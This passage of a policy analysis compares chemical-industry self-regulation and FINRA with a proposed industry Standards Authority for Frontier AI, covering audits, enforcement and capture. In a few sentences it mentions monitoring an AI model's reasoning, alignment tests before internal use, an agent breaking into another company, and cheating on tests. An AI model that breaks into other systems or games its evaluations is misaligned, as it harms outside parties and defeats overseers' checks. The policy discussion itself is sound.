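With this correction, membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. The table gives the model's estimates for members' plants.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
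| Process accidents, and accidents involving breaches of safety rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so they can't be more frequent, yet the estimate without the programme is 6.70 for the subset and only 4.31 for all accidents. The researchers estimated each row separately, and the contradiction shows how imprecise the estimates are. The first two differences are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the third is not significant at that level.

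The researchers also tried matching, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That would be a cut of about 29%, from 2.25 to the 1.59 that members actually had, which is easier to believe than 69%. However, matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

Even the smaller estimate implies savings of about $180 million a year from avoided property damage alone. But when Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in members' accidents. The code may have worked mainly in its early years, or other companies may have caught up.

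### Who pays for an accident, and who for pollution

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that accidents fell and pollution didn't because accidents cost the company more. An explosion can wreck a company's equipment, injure its workers, raise its insurance premiums and bring lawsuits. Managers can often make one less likely by paying more attention to safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. The code may have directed managers' attention to safety, because chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and executives from leading companies put pressure on laggards at quarterly regional meetings.

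Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment or redesigning a process, and most of the benefit goes to people who live near the plant. Companies had to report some chemicals that the law did not restrict, so a company could release these without risking a fine.

On this explanation, Responsible Care made managers more aware of losses their own company would bear (*L* in the two-firm example), but did not make the company pay for harm to anyone else. A similar code for AI developers might do more to stop a company's agents from damaging its own systems than to stop its models from helping customers harm other people.

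This is an interpretation, because neither study measured why managers acted as they did. Another possibility, mentioned by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, is that managers prioritised the codes on accidents because the industry had created the programme in response to one. The two studies also used different instruments, so some of the contrast may come from their methods.

### Outside auditors

By 2002 the code added little to what the law already required. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that laws and regulations covered 75% of the code's original activities that year, up from 13% in 1988. The association made certification by independent auditors compulsory from 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

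This change tests the self-interest explanation. If companies already wanted to prevent accidents, an auditor should make little difference to their accident rate. If they were avoiding expensive work to reduce pollution, an effective auditor should make them do more of it, and their emissions should fall.

The results on accidents are consistent with this. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 facilities owned by 566 companies between 1996 and 2010. It compares the change in accidents at members' facilities after certification began with the change at other facilities over the same period, and finds no significant difference. But serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. If accidents were as common as in the earlier study, this study's 10,315 yearly observations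 would include only about 130.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants over the same years and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Their study did not confirm the preliminary evidence that had led Li and colleagues to suggest in 2014 that certification could help with pollution even though it didn't help with accidents.

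The likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system for setting environmental goals, measuring progress and reviewing the results, but did not certify its emissions. A plant with the right procedures could pass without reducing its emissions. The audits made it easier to catch a company without a proper system, but they did not make pollution more expensive. Campaigners and regulators could already see how much each plant reported releasing.

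Audits this limited might have had no effect on accidents or pollution whether or not self-interest explains the earlier difference, so the test provides only limited evidence about that explanation. The audits do show that an independent auditor is not enough if the auditor checks the wrong thing. The White House accord could have the same weakness, since its auditors will assess controls that each AI company largely designs for itself. An auditor could find that a developer follows its testing procedure perfectly even if the procedure misses the most dangerous capabilities.

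### Protecting other companies' share prices

Responsible Care was more successful at protecting the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For 735 companies with chemical operations, they compared the share price five days after an accident with the price they would expect from overall stock market movements. The difference shows roughly how much investors thought an accident at one company would cost the others.

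| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% of their share price |
| Between Bhopal and the programme (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
| After the programme began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

For comparison, an average accident lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%, and an employee's death lowered it by a further 2.6%.

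After 1989, other companies lost less when an accident happened at a member's plant than when it happened at a non-member's. Non-members benefited from this as much as members did, so they were free riding.

Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication, since earlier research had not found that members performed better. Members held thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After touring a local Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears and praised the company for being open. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach, so their explanation is partly a guess. They did test whether investors had gradually worried less as Bhopal receded into the past, and found no significant decline of this kind.

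This success probably weakened the companies' motive to police each other. If an accident at a careless competitor reduces the value of a $10 billion chemical company by 1.1%, the company loses $110 million, which is a good reason to send engineers to help the competitor or to demand its expulsion. If the loss is close to zero, the company has little reason to interfere. Responsible Care reduced the kind of shared danger that had led nuclear utilities to accept INPO's inspections, without first making sure that its members were careful.

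The effect on a company's care at its own plants is less clear. After an accident, the company still has to pay for its own wrecked equipment and lawsuits, and investors punish it much more than they punish its competitors. Opening a plant to visitors may also make its managers more careful, because neighbours who know what the plant does can ask better questions. The fall in accidents is compatible with this, although the pollution studies show no similar benefit. But a public that worries less about chemical plants is less likely to demand stricter laws, so companies have less to fear from being careless.

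King and Lenox contrast a shared reputation with a shared fishery. A fishermen's union can save the fishery only by getting its members to catch fewer fish, whereas a trade association can restore its members' reputation by changing public opinion, even if their plants pollute as much as before.

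## An industry-run standards body for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could resemble the nuclear industry's inspectors or the chemical industry's early code. Most of the published details come from reporters' anonymous sources, and the companies have confirmed much less.

### What the companies have said

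In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay proposing an American body that would test the most powerful models before release. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that he wanted the body to have industry funding, federal oversight and a board of independent technical experts. The reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

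The heads of the other two companies preferred different arrangements, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release as the FAA can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog.

OpenAI has said the most in public. On 9 September, its head of global affairs promised that the company would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He said these standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).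 Both statements left open what powers the body would have and who would belong to it.

### What unnamed sources have said

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 at the latest, without government oversight. A detailed Chinese summary of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four tasks. The Authority would:

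- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for outside auditors and certify those who meet them

The last task is relevant to the White House accord, whose signatories must hire auditors by the end of December. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her firm sells such assessments.

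The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that the center had the resources for harder tests in the future. Membership was also unsettled, and the sources expected Meta and many developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to stay outside the first round of assessments.

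The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both are respected experts with potential conflicts of interest. METR would presumably need a certificate from the Authority to continue auditing, and the Foundation owns a large stake in one of the companies the Authority would assess. The group had not yet contacted everyone on the list, so the names indicate little more than the kind of person the founders wanted.

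### How the federal version failed

The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

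Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang seem to have contributed to the failure. 李 attributes it to their opposition, and *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved. The resulting plan is weaker than what any of the three companies' leaders had asked for in July, since all of them had wanted governments to take part.

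No news of a launch had appeared by early December. Five days after The Information's report, the White House accord gave the companies another forum for setting standards, this one including Meta and Nvidia. The accord may have taken over some of the Authority's purpose, or the founders may still be negotiating.

### How FINRA works

The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates about 3,000 American brokerage firms. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them. It can also expel a firm, which effectively ends that firm's business with the public.

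The SEC oversees FINRA. FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can rewrite them. It also hears appeals against FINRA's decisions, and those appeals can then go to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably cannot exercise that much power without government review.

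Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that Congress has set up bodies similar to FINRA for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. In each case membership is compulsory, the industry pays, and a public agency can overrule the body. So although people call this self-regulation, brokers never had a choice about whether to join, while AI developers would.

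| | FINRA | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory | Undecided |
| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not set out |
| **Governing board** | 12 public governors and 10 from the industry | Not set out |
| **Public supervisor** | The SEC | None |

### FINRA's record

Even with these powers, FINRA has not kept bad brokers out of the industry. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used FINRA's public database to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which here includes settled customer complaints as well as regulatory penalties and crimes. At some of the largest firms, the figure was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

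About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Roughly 72 out of every 100 therefore kept their jobs or soon returned to the industry. Those who were rehired tended to join firms whose staff already had more misconduct on their records.

These figures show the limits of disclosure. Anyone could look up an adviser's record, yet some firms hired known offenders and customers kept using them. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to make firms with unusually many such brokers set money aside, which gives the firms a direct financial reason to care whom they hire. The figures can't show whether FINRA reduces misconduct, because there is no comparable group of brokers outside it.

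FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest of its time, even though it and its predecessor had regulated his brokerage firm for decades before he confessed in December 2008. The fraud was in his advisory business, over which FINRA had limited authority. The SEC missed it too, despite receiving detailed warnings, so having two inspectors didn't help, just as it hadn't at Davis-Besse.

### Arguing from other industries

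Supporters of an industry body can point to better records than FINRA's in aviation and nuclear power. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from these industries in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, and conclude that voluntary schemes can play an important role in AI governance by using companies' expertise and resources. They also see a role for government, and address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators.

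The case studies were chosen from industries in which joint bodies had been key to improving safety. They can show how a successful scheme works but not how often schemes fail. A sample that included the chemical industry's code would look less encouraging, because that code did not measurably reduce pollution.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics say the two fields differ too much for such comparisons because software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, AI progresses faster, and nothing has produced the agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that these differences can make a comparison useful, since we can learn from why a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. Many of the works she reviewed argue this way against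 Altman's preferred model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had trouble enforcing its rules even for physical materials.

On this view, an argument from the success of older schemes must also show that AI in late 2026 has the conditions that made them work.

### Reputation and secrecy

Nuclear utilities policed each other because an accident at one plant could close all of them. AI developers also share a reputation, since legislators and the public tend to speak of "AI" as one thing. According to an April article in Lawfare, 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. If someone used one developer's model to cause a catastrophe, every developer would probably face new restrictions.

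Customers distinguish more finely between developers. A business that loses confidence in OpenAI can buy from Anthropic the same week, whereas a household in 1979 could not change its electricity supplier. A moderate failure at one developer may therefore benefit its competitors. The premise that developers share a reputation holds for disasters, but only weakly for the smaller failures that an inspector would find most often.

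A shared reputation leads to mutual policing only if companies can see what the others do. Developers can study a rival's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but they cannot see its training runs, its internal models or its monitoring. INPO solved a similar problem by borrowing engineers from other utilities to help inspect plants. An AI company would probably not let a competitor's engineer examine its next product, and antitrust law would make such a visit risky for both companies.

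Permanent staff who work for no developer could carry out inspections instead. Thomas would let companies lend people only to the committees that draft rules, and would leave inspection to full-time employees. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that a developer will accept outside inspectors. This condition is missing today, but the founders could meet much of it themselves by giving the Authority's staff a right of access that no single member could withdraw.

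### Measuring safety

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a brokerage inspector's check that the money in a client's account matches the books. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison of developers' frameworks with international standards, found that existing standards are often abstract, were not written for frontier AI, and change too slowly to keep up with it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, notes that AI has no agreed way of deciding when a model becomes dangerous, whereas nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with set safeguards for each.

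That proposal would have government agencies define the hazard levels. The Authority would leave this to the industry, which has more of the relevant knowledge but also more to gain from a low rating. Knowledge may not be enough, however, since Anthropic's quick biology tests could no longer determine whether its models were dangerous.

Lehane wants industry standards to start with monitoring, and says OpenAI now records and reviews everything its model Astra does, including its written reasoning. OpenAI also requires an alignment test before wider use inside the company. Both practices are relatively easy to check, since an auditor could confirm whether the monitoring covers every internal use and whether the test came before the wider use.

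These are facts about procedures, and the chemical companies' auditors also checked procedures, with no visible effect on accidents or emissions. But an AI developer that monitors all its agents has a chance of stopping an agent that breaks into another company, so a procedure this specific is worth more than a general management system. For now, an Authority could measure whether members take certain precautions much better than it could measure whether their models are safe.

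### Punishing a member

Stan notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers, and Thomas considers enforcement the least developed part of even the proposals for a supervised body. A purely private body could withdraw a certificate, publish a finding or expel a member. An expelled AI developer could keep selling the same model to the same customers, unlike an expelled broker, who loses the right to trade for the public.

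Expulsion would hurt a company only if people outside the Authority acted on it. Insurers might charge more, as the nuclear plants' insurer can, or the government might refuse to buy from companies without a certificate. Neither step has to wait for Congress.

The small number of founders makes it harder to punish any of them. If the three companies paid equal shares, expelling one would cut the budget by a third. INPO, by contrast, could lose a utility and keep operating. Thomas suggests raising the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers. That would reduce each developer's influence over the budget, but a private body cannot impose such a charge.

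One encouraging feature is that a rule seldom burdens every company equally, so at least one member will want any given standard enforced against the others. Thomas counts on this rivalry, although with only three members, the companies could just as easily reach an understanding not to complain about one another.

### The government's powers in 2026

The US government has shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's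 request.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Developers can't read its rules. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

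A regulator's power to shut something down supports an industry body's standards only if the regulator uses it over the same problems the standards address. At Peach Bottom, the nuclear regulator's shutdown order gave force to INPO's criticism because both concerned how the plant was run. The reported plan for the Authority doesn't connect its standards to the Commerce Department's power in this way. A developer could break every standard without drawing the department's attention, or follow them all and still have to withdraw a model.

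Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the plants had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through.

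The study concerned air pollution and individual commitments, so it applies only loosely to an AI standards body. The finding about threats favours the Authority, since its founders do not seem to be acting under threat. The other two findings do not, because nobody in government watches American AI developers as closely as environmental inspectors watch a large factory, and a careless developer that joined would probably change least. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

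The standards body could be linked to the government without a new law. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The new body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed the approved version. Some works in Hatz's review favour a similar division of labour, in which private auditors check security and management under public supervision, and public bodies test the models where safety depends on it most.

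The White House was also considering whether to give legal force to its own accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, the Authority's certificates for auditors could quickly become valuable.

### Rivals outside

The law protects FINRA's members from being undercut by unregistered brokers, but the Authority's members would have no such protection from developers that didn't join. If members spent an extra month on tests, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer could use that month to win their customers, like the hasty firm in the two-firm example.

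Foreign competition has become harder to dismiss. In the July newsletter that described growing support for an AI version of FINRA, Fortune (2026) also reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had "shocked the world" with its model Kimi K3, and that President Xi Jinping continued to back open-source AI. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response, not at the frontier. If so, members could accept some delay on their most advanced models, because customers have fewer alternatives to them. But OpenAI has an interest in playing down the competition, and the same article predicts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier.

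A standards body backed by law could reach many developers outside its membership. Thomas would forbid cloud companies to host foreign models that had not passed the American tests, and would create a register of approved open-weight models. He admits that a determined individual could still obtain an unapproved one, but businesses account for most use and would mostly comply. The Authority could not impose either measure without legislation. Of the conditions that helped FINRA, protection from outside competitors is the hardest for a voluntary AI body to reproduce.

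### The case for founding it anyway

A weak body may still be better than none, and this one would at least have expert staff. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which the industry can offer but a government agency can't. INPO benefited from matching the utilities' pay. But people with such rare skills will find their next job at one of the companies they inspect, so the Authority would need strict rules on when its staff could move to those companies.

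The Authority could also act quickly. Frontier AI changes faster than federal rulemaking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), and a private body can rewrite a test the same week someone finds a way to cheat on it. But the Authority may be able to act quickly and still have no reason to. Thomas warns that a self-regulator under no pressure serves its own interests best by writing one acceptable set of rules and then stopping. In his design, the supervising agency can demand a new rule by a deadline and write it if the body fails to, whereas the Authority would face only the deadlines its members chose.

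The most persuasive argument for a standards body in September was that no federal law was coming. Congress was moving slowly before the midterm elections, and the White House was not pushing for new rules. This argument is somewhat weaker now that the Democrats have won both houses, although a bill would still need Trump's signature. A standards body already in operation could also help legislators by showing them which tests are practical before they make any compulsory.

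### The case against it

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reports that he questions who should write the rules and whom they are meant to benefit, but does not object to rules themselves.

The usual protection against capture is a board with an independent majority. But if the three founders choose the first independent members, those members will owe them their seats. Thomas proposes that Congress name the first group, or that a committee including government and civil society choose it. The founders could set up such a committee without a law, and whether they do will be an early sign of how independent they want the Authority to be. FINRA has an independent majority and SEC oversight, but critics described by the Washington Examiner still consider it opaque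 and unaccountable.

Smaller companies also fear that standards will keep them out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that labs that keep their models closed stand to gain if policymakers become more suspicious of open ones. Lehane answers that safety rules should apply only to the few well-funded labs with the most capable systems, and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Compliance costs those labs little compared with computing power.

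That answer depends on where the threshold is set. Thomas would begin with developers that have a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold he thought only a handful of models had passed. Kaplan has since disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less, including some that advanced the frontier, so a company could reach the frontier without meeting the threshold. A capability test would work better, but whoever designs it will decide which companies have to pay for compliance. Thomas gives that decision to the government for this reason, whereas the reported plan would give it to the Authority.

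The last objection is that the body would delay real regulation. According to 李's summary, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating an organisation, without necessarily solving the problem. The nuclear regulator set a precedent when it cut back inspections because of INPO.

OpenAI can reply that it is also asking for binding law. Lehane's article calls for mandatory national requirements and endorses two California bills on independent assessors and AI auditors. Voluntary safety frameworks also preceded California's SB 53 and gave legislators a basis for it. But OpenAI made these statements when Congress was unlikely to act soon. OpenAI will find it harder to stand by them in 2027 if a new Congress proposes rules stricter than the Authority's, and the Authority's founders can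 tell legislators that the industry already has a regulator.
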